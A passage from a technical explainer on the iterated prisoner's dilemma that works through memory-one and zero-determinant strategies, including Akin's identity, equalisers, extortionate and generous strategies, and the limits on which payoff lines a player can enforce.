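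Five of these replies add nothing to the polygon. A player who uses (1, 0, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0, 0) eventually defects forever, so both replies give the same payoffs as always defect. Likewise, (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1) lead to permanent cooperation and give the same payoffs as always cooperate. A player who uses (1, 1, 0, 0) repeats his opening move forever, so his pair of payoffs lies on the line between those of always cooperate and always defect. Each of the other 11 replies gives a corner for some game and some strategy of X, but usually several of them lie inside the polygon. In McAvoy and Nowak's example with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, X plays roughly (0.79, 0.89, 0.47, 0.08), and the polygon has six corners.

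Generous tit-for-tat contains entries of exactly 1, so the theorem does not cover it, but its area is easy to find directly. LaPorte and colleagues showed that against a reactive X, Y needs to remember only his own last move. What matters, then, is how often each of his moves follows each other one. He switches from C to D as often as he switches back, so his play is a mixture of steady cooperation, steady defection and alternation. These are the payoffs for each:

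| Y's play | X's payoff | Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Alternate between C and D | 2.17 | 3 |

If X's forgiveness is 1/3, Y gets the same payoff from alternating between cooperation and defection as from always cooperating. But when Y alternates, X gets 0 in the rounds where Y defects and 13/3 on average in the rounds where Y cooperates.

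The three points form a triangle, so X does not enforce a linear relationship between the payoffs, which would require all the points to lie on one line. She does keep Y from averaging more than 3. But Y can alternate instead of cooperating without lowering his own payoff, and X then loses 0.83 points a round.

### When Y can remember less than X

Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025), in *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, found that if the game is endless and additive, and X looks only at Y's last n moves, Y has a best reply that depends only on his own last n − 1 moves. If X looks only at Y's last move, Y needs no memory, because either always cooperating or always defecting is a best reply.

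Their proof starts from a deterministic best reply based on Y's own last n moves, which must eventually repeat some sequence of moves forever. With n = 3, for example, Y might repeat C, C, C, D in the donation game. After two Cs he sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, so he needs to remember a third move to know which comes next. This sequence can be split into two shorter ones, C forever and a repeating C, C, D. Every run of three moves in the long sequence occurs in exactly one of the shorter ones, so X's cooperation and Y's costs add up to the same totals. In an additive game these totals determine the payoff, so the payoff of the long sequence is a weighted average of the payoffs of the two shorter ones, and at least one of those must be at least as good as the long one. Both require a memory of only two moves, so the number of candidate strategies to check falls from 256 to 16.

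The theorem holds only if the game is additive, and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not. Suppose that in this game X always cooperates after Y cooperates, and cooperates with probability one half after he defects. Y then averages 3 a round if he always cooperates or always defects, but 3.25 if he alternates, which requires him to remember his own last move. The theorem also fails if X reacts to her own past moves as well as Y's.

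Lesigang and colleagues (2026) add that, in the additive case with n = 1, any opponent of X could be replaced by one who ignores the past and cooperates with a fixed probability, without changing either player's payoff. In the donation game, the triangle for generous tit-for-tat therefore flattens into a line segment, and the payoffs from alternating lie exactly halfway between those from always cooperating and always defecting.

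Which moves a player remembers can matter more than how many. In an example by LaPorte and colleagues, cooperation costs 1 and brings the other player 3. X cooperates for certain if Y cooperated in both of the last two rounds, with probability 0.85 if Y cooperated in one of them, and never if Y cooperated in neither. Two players who both use this strategy earn 2 each per round, and nobody who also looks only at the other's last two moves can earn more against X. But a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting earns 2.05 against X, and he needs to remember only his own last move.

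### Where a longer memory pays

The substitute for a long-memory strategy depends on who X is. For example, the earlier Y who repeats C, C, D earns 1/3 of a point per round against always defect. The substitute that matched him against generous tit-for-tat, if it opened with C, would cooperate in every round against always defect and earn nothing.

The result also doesn't cover an X who changes her strategy during the game. Press and Dyson write that this case is less clear-cut, because X must observe Y for a while before she can respond to his behaviour. If both players learn, extra memory may even be a disadvantage. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (2022), Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues had pairs of learners play the endless donation game. Some learners chose among memory-one strategies, and others only among reactive or unconditional ones. They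 found that the smaller sets of strategies can dominate the larger ones.

A longer memory most clearly helps Y when he meets several opponents and does not know which one he is facing. Suppose X either tosses a fair coin in every round or is a reactive player who cooperates with probability 0.9 after Y cooperates and 0.1 after Y defects. Y should always defect against the coin-tosser, earning 3 a round, and always cooperate against the reactive player, earning 2.7. If he spends the first fifty rounds of a very long game finding out which one he has met, he averages close to 2.85 over the two opponents. No memory-one strategy can do that, because a memory-one player who earns 3 from the coin-tosser must keep defecting once he has defected, so he also defects forever against the reactive player and earns 1.4 a round.

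In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight searched numerically for the memory-one strategy with the highest average payoff against each of 1,000 randomly drawn pairs of memory-one opponents. Many of the strategies they found were far from extortionate. An extortionate strategy tries to claim a larger share of the gains than its opponent gets. The average gap to the nearest extortionate strategy was equivalent to a difference of about 0.3 in each of the four probabilities that define a memory-one strategy.

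For 152 pairs of opponents, they also optimised a strategy called Gambler, which uses the last move of each player and the opponent's first two moves, and has 17 probabilities, including one for the opening move. In games of 500 rounds, repeated 200 times, Gambler never earned less than the best memory-one strategy, as expected, because every memory-one strategy is a special case of Gambler. It often earned more, which suggests that the opponent's first two moves help to tell the two opponents apart. However, the search tuned Gambler to each pair in advance, so the result doesn't show whether a player could work out a good strategy for unknown opponents. Computing a best reply to a random mixture of opponents can itself be hard, as Zhu and Lin (2026) discuss in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*.

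*The Art of War* (Lee, Harper and Fryer, 2015) studies players who have to learn about their opponents as they play. Its information player is a program that records its games with every other member of a population. In its first ten rounds with someone, it picks the moves that reveal most about the other's four probabilities. Copies of the program pick their moves by the same rule, so they can recognise one another. With 5% of moves flipped at random, ten rounds were enough to identify 98% of players who used the hardest strategy to detect, though the program also mistook one copy in ten for a stranger. After those ten rounds, it cooperates with its copies and uses the best strategy it can find against everyone else.

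That best strategy depends on how common the copies are. Let f be the share of newcomers in a large population, and write $s_{NR}$ for a newcomer's payoff against a resident, $s_{RN}$ for a resident's payoff against a newcomer, and so on. The newcomers' average advantage is

$$f\,(s_{NN} - s_{RN}) + (1-f)\,(s_{NR} - s_{RR})$$

Suppose the residents play tit-for-tat in the donation game with cost 1 and benefit 3, and errors are rare. Two residents earn an average of 1 each per round, because errors keep setting off retaliation. Let f be the newcomers' share of the population. The newcomers' average payoff per round exceeds the residents' by 1 − f if they cooperate with everyone, and by 3f − 1 if they cooperate with one another but defect against residents. Newcomers therefore do better to cooperate with residents until they become the majority, and then to defect against them. A memory-one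 player can neither estimate f nor tell copies of itself from residents.

Lee and colleagues put a single newcomer into a population of 99 residents and ran the simulation until one type had taken over. They repeated this at least 10,000 times for each pairing. In each generation, every player made one move against every other player. A newcomer with no advantage would take over 1% of the time. Two of the residents' strategies, one extortionate and one generous, belong to the family that Press and Dyson discovered. The generous one bears a larger share of any losses. The table compares the information player with the most successful memory-one newcomer.

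| Residents' strategy | Information player takes over | Best memory-one newcomer takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 58% | 59% (always defect) |
| Always defect | 5.5% | 3.7% (tit-for-tat) |
| Tit-for-tat | 44% | 49% (always cooperate) |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.0% | 0.05% (always defect) |
| Generous | 16% | 21% (always cooperate) |
| Extortionate | 51% | 55% (always cooperate) |

Against four of the six resident strategies, some memory-one newcomer did slightly better than the information player, partly because the latter spends its first ten rounds testing. But only the information player beat the 1% mark against all six, and no memory-one newcomer ever took over a population of information players in these runs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a player who imitated the program's opening moves might pass for a copy and receive its cooperation, but they did not test such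 an opponent.

None of this contradicts Press and Dyson's result, since the information player gains by treating different opponents differently. Simulations that restrict everyone to memory-one strategies can still mislead for another reason. LaPorte and colleagues point out that, against a memory-one resident, memory-two newcomers can reach only the payoffs that memory-one newcomers can reach, but randomly drawn memory-two strategies produce these payoffs with different frequencies than randomly drawn memory-one strategies do. How often a resident population meets a dangerous newcomer can therefore depend on how long a memory newcomers may have.

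## The constraint a memory-one strategy puts on long-run play

Over any number of rounds, the number of times a player switches from cooperation to defection and the number of times she switches from defection to cooperation differ by at most one. If she uses a memory-one strategy, her four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round, determine how often she switches after each outcome. Since she must switch equally often in both directions in the long run, these probabilities give an equation that the long-run frequencies of the four outcomes must satisfy against any opponent.

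### The identity

Let X use a memory-one strategy while Y plays anything at all. Write $v_{t,CC}$ for the probability that round t ends in CC, and so on for the other outcomes. X cooperates in round t with probability $c_t = v_{t,CC} + v_{t,CD}$. Her chance of cooperating in the next round is a weighted sum of her four probabilities:

$$c_{t+1} = p_{CC}\,v_{t,CC} + p_{CD}\,v_{t,CD} + p_{DC}\,v_{t,DC} + p_{DD}\,v_{t,DD}$$

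Subtracting her chance of cooperating now gives

$$c_{t+1} - c_t = (p_{CC}-1)\,v_{t,CC} + (p_{CD}-1)\,v_{t,CD} + p_{DC}\,v_{t,DC} + p_{DD}\,v_{t,DD}$$

Now add up the first n rounds, from round 0 to round n − 1. On the left, $c_1$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as do $c_2$, $c_3$ and so on, and only $c_n - c_0$ remains. This is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1 however large n is. Dividing by n therefore gives something that shrinks to zero. If the average frequencies of the four outcomes approach long-run values v, these satisfy

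$$(p_{CC}-1)\,v_{CC} + (p_{CD}-1)\,v_{CD} + p_{DC}\,v_{DC} + p_{DD}\,v_{DD} = 0$$

The derivation does not use Y's strategy. His play affects the four frequencies, but they satisfy the equation whatever he does.

Theorists usually call this result Akin's lemma, after the mathematician Ethan Akin, though the argument is older. In *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (1997), Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund used the same cancellation for strategies that fix the opponent's payoff. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund extended it to all the strategies Press and Dyson had discovered. In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Akin stated it for every memory-one strategy and credited the proof to them.

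For simple strategies, the equation can be read off directly:

| X's strategy | Coefficients of $v_{CC}, v_{CD}, v_{DC}, v_{DD}$ | What Y's play must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0, −1, 1, 0 | $v_{CD} = v_{DC}$ |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0, −1, 0, 1 | $v_{CD} = v_{DD}$ |
| Grim | 0, −1, 0, 0 | $v_{CD} = 0$ |
| Repeat own last move, (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Nothing |

When X plays grim, the share of rounds that end in CD shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer. CD is the only outcome in which X scores less than Y, so no opponent can beat grim in the long run. *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (Ueda, 2020) gives this explanation and also shows that the identity holds in games with more moves. The same cancellation works for each move separately, so a player with M moves imposes up to M − 1 independent constraints.

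In a game that may end, X's opening probability $p_0$ enters as well:

$$v_{CC} + v_{CD} = (1-\delta)\,p_0 + \delta\,(p_{CC}v_{CC} + p_{CD}v_{CD} + p_{DC}v_{DC} + p_{DD}v_{DD})$$

As δ approaches 1, this turns back into the identity for the endless game.

### From frequencies to payoffs

Y's payoff minus X's is 5 in a CD round, −5 in a DC round and 0 otherwise. Tit-for-tat's constraint $v_{CD} = v_{DC}$ therefore means both players have the same average payoff. The constraint for win-stay lose-shift doesn't give such a simple relation between the payoffs, because it leaves the split between CC and DC rounds open.

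To get a payoff relationship, X can choose her probabilities so that the four coefficients are themselves built from the payoffs. Suppose that for some numbers α, β and γ, not all zero,

$$\begin{aligned}
p_{CC}-1 &= \alpha R + \beta R + \gamma\\
p_{CD}-1 &= \alpha S + \beta T + \gamma\\
p_{DC} &= \alpha T + \beta S + \gamma\\
p_{DD} &= \alpha P + \beta P + \gamma
\end{aligned}$$

Put these into the identity and collect the terms. The terms with α add up to $\alpha s_X$, those with β add up to $\beta s_Y$, and those with γ add up to γ because the frequencies sum to 1. What remains is

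$$\alpha s_X + \beta s_Y + \gamma = 0$$

A memory-one strategy that satisfies the four equations is a zero-determinant strategy, and it enforces this line against every opponent.

The name "zero-determinant" comes from Press and Dyson's proof. In their determinant formula, the second column contains exactly X's four coefficients, and the numerator for $\alpha s_X + \beta s_Y + \gamma$ has $\alpha S_X + \beta S_Y + \gamma$ as its last column. X chooses the coefficients to make these two columns equal, so the determinant is zero. That proof needs a unique stationary distribution, which two tit-for-tat players don't have. The identity still applies to them, so their average payoffs are always equal. McAvoy and Hauert (2016), in *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces*, prefer the name "autocratic strategies" because the enforced relationship is what matters, and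 it also exists in games where players choose from a continuous range of moves.

Since three numbers have to produce four probabilities, most memory-one strategies do not qualify. Eliminating α, β and γ for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 leaves a single condition:

$$3p_{CC} + p_{DD} = 1 + 2p_{CD} + 2p_{DC}$$

Only three of the 16 deterministic strategies satisfy this condition. Two are tit-for-tat and (0, 0, 0, 1), which cooperates only after mutual defection and enforces $2s_X + 3s_Y = 10$. The third, (1, 1, 0, 0), satisfies it only with α = β = γ = 0, so it enforces nothing. Generous tit-for-tat fails the condition, which is consistent with the triangle of payoffs that Y could reach against it. Hilbe and colleagues show that in the donation game the condition becomes $p_{CC} + p_{DD} = p_{CD} + p_{DC}$. Every reactive strategy satisfies this, including generous tit-for-tat.

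Akin found a way to write the constraint for the other strategies too. It needs one more quantity, the share m of rounds in which the two players make different moves. For win-stay lose-shift this gives

$$3s_X + 7s_Y = 30 - 15m$$

Y can move off any single line by changing m. A strategy is zero-determinant if the term with m drops out.

### An opponent who always gets 2 points

Suppose X wants Y to average exactly 2 points, halfway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Her own payoff doesn't matter here, so α = 0. Y's payoffs after CC, CD, DC and DD are 3, 5, 0 and 1, which differ from 2 by 1, 3, −2 and −1. If X makes her four coefficients equal to these differences multiplied by some negative number −φ, the identity forces Y's average difference from 2 to be zero. Her strategy is then

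$$(1-\varphi,\ 1-3\varphi,\ 2\varphi,\ \varphi)$$

All four are probabilities as long as φ is at most 1/3, and φ = 1/3 gives (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3). With these values, if X cooperated and Y got more than 2 in the last round, X switches to defection with probability 1/3 for each point above 2. If X defected and Y got less than 2, she switches to cooperation with probability 1/3 for each point below 2.

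If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in two thirds of the rounds. Y averages 2/3 × 3 = 2, and X averages 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 5, or about 3.67. If Y always defects, X never cooperates twice in a row and cooperates in a quarter of the rounds. Y again averages 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = 2, while X averages 0.75.

| Y's play | X's payoff | Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.67 | 2 |
| Repeat C, C, D | 2.93 | 2 |
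| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 |
| Always defect | 0.75 | 2 |

Theorists call such strategies equalisers. Boerlijst and colleagues published the general formula in 1997, fifteen years before Press and Dyson's paper. They point out that two players who both use equalisers are in a Nash equilibrium, since neither can change their own payoff by switching. But this also means that neither loses anything by switching, and if both switch, they will probably no longer be in equilibrium.

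### How far the total can drift

The identity concerns long-run averages, but the cancellation also works for any finite number of rounds. For the equaliser above, Y's expected payoff in round t exceeds 2 by exactly $3(c_t - c_{t+1})$. Y can therefore gain a point above 2 only in a round that lowers X's chance of cooperating by a third. Adding up n rounds gives

$$\text{Y's expected total} - 2n = 3\,(c_0 - c_n)$$

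Y's expected total stays within 3 points of what he would earn at 2 points a round, however long the game lasts. He reaches the upper limit if X cooperates in the first round and he defects, because he then earns 5 points, 3 more than 2. If he keeps defecting, his expected lead over 2 points a round settles at 2.25 points in total.

*Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) proves a bound like this for every zero-determinant strategy, in games with any finite number of players and moves. Ueda also simulated this equaliser against an opponent who, after a first round of mutual cooperation, chooses every move by tossing a coin. Averaged over a million runs, Y's total stayed within the 3-point bound. The formula above predicts that it settles 12/7, or about 1.7 points, above the target.

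Ueda is mainly interested in games where long-run averages do not exist. In his example, X plays tit-for-tat and Y alternates between cooperating and defecting in ever longer blocks, each ending at a power of three. Y cooperates in rounds 2 and 3, defects in rounds 4 to 9, cooperates in rounds 10 to 27, defects in rounds 28 to 81, and so on. Both players get 3 points in nearly every round of a cooperative block and 1 point in nearly every round of a defecting block. Their running averages keep swinging between about 1.5 and 2.5, so $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are undefined and the statement $s_X = s_Y$ has no meaning. But the players' total scores never differ by more than 5 points, so their averages are at most about 0.06 apart after 81 rounds, and the gap tends to zero as play continues.

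This is a cleaner statement of what a zero-determinant strategy does, though it departs less from earlier work than Ueda suggests. Akin's proof already allowed for averages that never settle, by applying the identity to every set of frequencies that the running averages keep returning to. For equalisers, the 1997 proof by Boerlijst and colleagues gives the exact deviation after n rounds. Ueda adds the general bound and the observation that X might look for the strategy that minimises it.

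### What X has to do, and what she can't count on

The proof assumes very little about Y. He can change his strategy in every round. Press and Dyson considered whether this would let him escape the constraint and showed with a separate argument that it would not. He can even see X's current move before choosing his own. Suppose he defects whenever she cooperates and cooperates whenever she defects. Against the equaliser, play is then CD in two fifths of the rounds and DC in the other three fifths, so Y averages 2/5 × 5 = 2, the same as he would without seeing her move.

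One condition is that X's next move depends only on the last outcome. If she also looked at the round before, her chance of cooperating after CD would vary with Y's earlier moves, so there would be no fixed number to put into the equation. Glynatsi and colleagues show that strategies with longer memory satisfy a similar identity that involves the frequencies of longer histories.

Her probabilities must also stay the same during the game. If X moves from one equaliser to another, each stretch of play brings its own deviation of up to a few points, and these can add up. But if she keeps each strategy for 1,000 rounds, a few points are only a few thousandths of a point per round. Press and Dyson also advise her to change slowly, but their reason is that she must average over many rounds to see clearly how Y behaves. In a letter to the magazine Inference (2021), Akin argues that real players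 wouldn't keep their strategies fixed, because each can estimate what the other is doing after a while and respond to it. He describes the result as a kind of negotiation without communication.

The bounds apply to expected totals, and the total in a single game can fall well outside them. Against the equaliser, a Y who always cooperates gets 3 points with probability 2/3 in each round and otherwise nothing, so after 100 rounds he expects 200 points with a standard deviation of 14. Only about one game in six ends within 3 points of 200. After 10,000 rounds the standard deviation of the total is 141 points, but that is only 0.014 points per round, so his average still settles at 2. Tit-for-tat never randomises, so its 5-point bound holds in every game.

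X could hold Y's total close to the target in every game, not just in expectation, if she kept track of everything Y had earned so far. Boerlijst and colleagues describe a player who cooperates until the opponent's average payoff exceeds the target, defects until it falls below, and then repeats. With a target of 2 points per round, this keeps Y's total within 3 points of twice the number of rounds.

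The identity doesn't determine how quickly payoffs approach the line either. The equaliser holds Y's long-run average at 2 for any φ between 0 and 1/3, but his total deviation from that target is only bounded by 1/φ. With φ = 1/300, X's strategy is roughly (0.997, 0.99, 0.007, 0.003), so she mostly repeats her own last move. If she opens with cooperation and Y always defects, he collects 5 points a round until she first switches, which takes 100 rounds on average. His expected total lead over the target grows to 225 points, and after 1,000 rounds he still averages about 2.2. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* calls φ the convergence factor for this reason.

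Any memory-one strategy can be slowed down in the same way. Akin points out that mixing one with (1, 1, 0, 0) multiplies all four coefficients by the same factor, which leaves the constraint unchanged. For example, an equal mixture of tit-for-tat and (1, 1, 0, 0) is (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0). Like tit-for-tat, it gives both players the same average payoff, but the bound on the gap between their expected totals is 10 points instead of 5.

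## The payoff lines a player can and cannot enforce in the prisoner's dilemma

X can hold Y's payoff at any level from 1 to 3, but she cannot fix her own. She can make her gains above 1 three times Y's, but she cannot make them a third of Y's. These limits exist because the four numbers X would use to enforce a line must all be probabilities.

The limits are easiest to see when the line has the form

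$$s_X - \kappa = \chi\,(s_Y - \kappa)$$

The baseline κ is the payoff at which both players score the same. The slope χ is the number of points X moves away from the baseline for each point Y moves away from it. To enforce this line, X takes the strategy that repeats her own last move, (1, 1, 0, 0), and adds a correction:

$$\mathbf p = (1,1,0,0) + \varphi\,\big[(S_X-\kappa) - \chi\,(S_Y-\kappa)\big]$$

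Here φ is a scale factor that she can choose freely. The corrections are the four coefficients in the identity for long-run play, so they average to zero against any opponent, which gives the line. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are

$$\begin{aligned}
p_{CC} &= 1-\varphi(\chi-1)(3-\kappa)\\
p_{CD} &= 1-\varphi\,[\kappa+\chi(5-\kappa)]\\
p_{DC} &= \varphi\,[5-\kappa+\chi\kappa]\\
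p_{DD} &= \varphi(\chi-1)(\kappa-1)
\end{aligned}$$

The top two numbers start at 1 and can only go down, while the bottom two start at 0 and can only go up. If all four corrections have the right sign, X can make φ small enough to keep every number between 0 and 1. Whether a line is possible in an endless game therefore depends only on the signs.

### Fixing the opponent's payoff

Dividing the equation of the line by χ shows that $s_Y$ gets closer to κ as χ grows. If φ shrinks at the same time so that the product φχ stays the same, the strategy approaches an equaliser. With φ now standing for that product, it is

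$$\big(1-\varphi(3-\kappa),\ 1-\varphi(5-\kappa),\ \varphi\kappa,\ \varphi(\kappa-1)\big)$$

The first probability is at most 1 only if κ is at most 3, and the last is at least 0 only if κ is at least 1. Every target κ from 1 to 3 works, provided φ exceeds neither 1/κ nor 1/(5 − κ). No strategy of any kind lets X fix Y's payoff outside this range, because Y gets at least 1 if he always defects and at most 3 if he always cooperates.

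The table shows an equaliser for three targets, each with the largest possible φ.

| Y's payoff | X's strategy | X's payoff if Y always cooperates | X's payoff if Y always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 0, 1/4, 0) | 4.33 | 1 |
| 2 | (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) | 3.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3) | 3 | 0.5 |

Press and Dyson give a formula for the target that uses only two of X's probabilities:

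$$s_Y = \frac{(1-p_{CC})\,P + p_{DD}\,R}{(1-p_{CC}) + p_{DD}}$$

The target is a weighted average of 1 and 3, where the weight on 1 is the chance that X defects after mutual cooperation and the weight on 3 is the chance that she cooperates after mutual defection. In the middle row both chances are 1/3, so Y gets 2.

X could also slowly change the payoff she sets for Y in response to his moves. Press and Dyson suggest that she could reward any arbitrary property of his last 1,000 moves. If both players know about equalisers, they can agree to set each other's payoffs to 3. If Y then secretly defects in every round, he still gets 3 but X's payoff falls to 0.5, and she can respond by lowering the payoff she sets for him.

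*Equal pay for all prisoners* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes these strategies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Prisoner's Dilemma* lists them under the name "dictator".

### Why X cannot fix her own payoff

To fix her own payoff at κ, X would need a slope of 0. Her corrections would then be φ times the difference between her own payoff and κ:

$$\big(1+\varphi(3-\kappa),\ 1-\varphi\kappa,\ \varphi(5-\kappa),\ \varphi(1-\kappa)\big)$$

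If φ is positive, the first probability is at most 1 only if κ is at least 3, and the last is at least 0 only if κ is at most 1. If φ is negative, the second probability is at most 1 only if κ is at most 0, and the third is at least 0 only if κ is at least 5. No κ meets both conditions in either case, so φ must be 0, which leaves the strategy (1, 1, 0, 0) that enforces nothing.

X cannot fix her own average payoff with a longer-memory strategy either, however much memory it uses. If Y always cooperates, X gets 3 or 5 in every round, so she averages at least 3. If Y always defects, she gets 0 or 1 and averages at most 1.

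This holds for the prisoner's dilemma but not for repeated games in general. In *Linear algebraic structure of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, Ueda and Tanaka (2018) constructed a two-player game in which one player can fix both payoffs at once.

### Extortion

X can do the next best thing, which is to tie her payoff to Y's on unequal terms. An extortionate strategy uses the mutual defection payoff, 1, as its baseline and a slope above 1. Both players' gains above 1 are then in a fixed ratio, with X getting χ points for each point Y gets. Setting κ = 1 gives

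$$\big(1-2\varphi(\chi-1),\ 1-\varphi(4\chi+1),\ \varphi(\chi+4),\ 0\big)$$

The signs are right for every χ of at least 1, so X can demand any ratio. The largest of the three multiples of φ is 4χ + 1, because it is at least χ + 4 whenever χ is at least 1. The only limit on φ is therefore

$$0 < \varphi \le \frac{1}{4\chi+1}$$

For χ = 3 the limit is 1/13. Press and Dyson use half of that, 1/26, which gives (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). After mutual cooperation, X defects about one time in seven. She cooperates half the time after she cooperated and Y defected, about a quarter of the time after she defected and he cooperated, and never after mutual defection.

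Against an opponent who always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. If X cooperates in a share c of the rounds, then

$$c = \tfrac{11}{13}\,c + \tfrac{7}{26}\,(1-c)$$

so c = 7/11. She averages 41/11, or 3.73, and he averages 21/11, or 1.91. Their gains above 1 are 30/11 and 10/11, which is three to one.

Against an opponent who always defects, the two players end up in permanent mutual defection. Both get the mutual-defection payoff of 1 and neither gains anything above it, so both sides of the equation are zero.

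Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin each round, X's chance of cooperating is 35/52 if she has just cooperated and 7/52 if she has just defected. She therefore cooperates in 7/24 of the rounds. She averages 2.56 and he averages 1.52, so their gains are 1.56 and 0.52, again in a ratio of three to one.

Doubling φ to its limit of 1/13 gives (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0). The payoffs against these three opponents stay the same, because X now switches twice as often in both directions. Against an opponent who reacts to her moves, φ can change where on the line the players' payoffs fall. Press and Dyson avoid the extreme values of φ because those values make endless cycles of retaliation more likely.

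X's payoff rises more and more slowly as she demands a higher ratio. These are the payoffs if Y always cooperates, which is the best he can do:

| Slope χ | X's payoff | Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| Limit as χ grows | 4.33 | 1 |

Y can always get 1 by defecting, so he gains from cooperating only what he earns above 1. If X raises the slope from 2 to 10, she gains 0.63 points a round, and Y's reward for cooperating falls from 1.25 points a round to 0.31. As the slope grows without limit, Y's reward shrinks to zero and X's strategy approaches the equaliser with target 1.

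An extortionate player X never earns less than her opponent Y in this game. She would do so only on the part of the line where both players average less than 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and they can't reach it because the two payoffs in a round always add up to at least 2. If T + S were less than 2P, a round in which only one player cooperates would be worse for the pair than mutual defection. Both players could then average less than P, and X would fall χ times as far below P as Y. Chen, Wang and Fu (2022), in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, note that win-stay lose-shift can outperform a seemingly formidable zero-determinant strategy in such games.

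### Generosity and fairness

No strategy lets X enforce a line with the baseline at 1 and a slope below 1, which would give Y the larger share of the gains. If Y always cooperates, X gets at least 3 and Y gets at most 3, so Y cannot gain more than X. In Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, Press nevertheless described slopes below 1 as a way for X to be generous.

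The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found another way in a 2012 commentary on Press and Dyson's paper. They kept the slope above 1 and moved the baseline to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. The two payoffs in a round never add up to more than 6, so the players cannot both average more than 3. The line therefore divides losses, and a slope of 2 means that X loses two points for each point Y loses. Setting κ = 3 gives

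$$\big(1,\ 1-\varphi(2\chi+3),\ \varphi(3\chi+2),\ 2\varphi(\chi-1)\big)$$

with φ at most 1/(3χ + 2). For χ = 2 and φ = 1/10, the strategy is (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2).

If Y always cooperates, play settles into mutual cooperation and both players get 3. If Y always defects, X cooperates in 2/9 of the rounds and averages 0.78, while Y averages 1.89. X falls short of 3 by 2.22 points and Y by 1.11, a ratio of two to one. If Y flips a coin each round, X averages 2.12 and Y averages 2.56, and their shortfalls of 0.88 and 0.44 are again two to one.

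A generous X gets 0.78 against a Y who always defects, whereas she would get 1 by always defecting too. Y also does worse by defecting, getting 1.89 instead of 3. He gains less by cooperating with an extortionate X, only 0.91 points if her slope is 3.

A slope of 1 makes the two players' payoffs equal, and κ drops out of the equation. The strategies that enforce this line are (1, 1 − 5φ, 5φ, 0) with φ up to 1/5. Tit-for-tat is the one with the largest φ, and it is the limiting case of both extortion and generosity.

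The baseline κ can also lie between 1 and 3. For κ = 2, χ = 2 and φ = 1/8, X plays (7/8, 0, 7/8, 1/8). Her payoff is then twice as far from 2 as Y's, in the same direction. X gets 3.25 and Y gets 2.63 if Y always cooperates, compared with 0.89 for X and 1.44 for Y if he always defects.

### The full range of slopes

The corrections for CC and DD have the right sign only if φ(χ − 1)(3 − κ) and φ(χ − 1)(κ − 1) are both at least zero. Their sum is 2φ(χ − 1). Unless χ is 1 or φ is 0, this sum must be positive, which means that κ lies between 1 and 3. The corrections for CD and DC add up to 5φ(χ + 1), which must also be at least zero. There are then two possibilities:

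- If φ is positive, χ must be at least 1. All four signs are then right.
- If φ is negative, χ must be −1 or lower.

X cannot enforce a line with a slope strictly between −1 and 1, so her payoff varies at least as much as Y's along any line she enforces.

With a negative φ, the corrections for CD and DC also have to have the right sign separately. This gives the limit

$$\chi \le -\max\left\{\frac{\kappa}{5-\kappa},\ \frac{5-\kappa}{\kappa}\right\}$$

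which Mirani and McAvoy state for general payoffs. At κ = 1 the slope has to be −4 or lower, at κ = 2.5 it can be as high as −1, and at κ = 3 the limit is −1.5. Strategies with very large positive and very large negative slopes approach the same equalisers. Chen and colleagues show that the equalisers form a plane that separates the two kinds of strategy.

On a line with a negative slope, one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, the strategy (2/3, 1, 0, 1) has κ = 2.5 and χ = −1, so it fixes the sum of the two payoffs at 5. If Y always cooperates, X gets 5 and Y gets 0. If Y always defects, X gets 0 and Y gets 5. Such a strategy is of little use to X when both players want points, because Y will defect.

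X can also enforce a negative slope by ignoring Y altogether. Suppose she tosses a fair coin in every round. His moves cannot depend on how the coin lands, so both payoffs depend only on how often he cooperates. If he always does, the payoffs are 4 and 1.5. If he never does, they are 0.5 and 3. All other cases lie on the straight line between these points. More generally, if X cooperates with probability p in every round, a formula by Dimou and McAvoy gives, for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0,

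$$\kappa = 1+3p-p^2, \qquad \chi = -\frac{4-p}{1+p}$$

For the coin this means κ = 2.25 and χ = −7/3.

These unconditional strategies are not zero-determinant strategies in this game, because they do not meet the condition relating the four probabilities. But they add no new lines to the endless game, because for every p the baseline and slope lie within the limits above, so some zero-determinant strategy enforces the same line. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2017) proves that, in games that may end, the only memory-one strategies that enforce a line are zero-determinant and unconditional ones.

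### X fixes the line, Y picks the point

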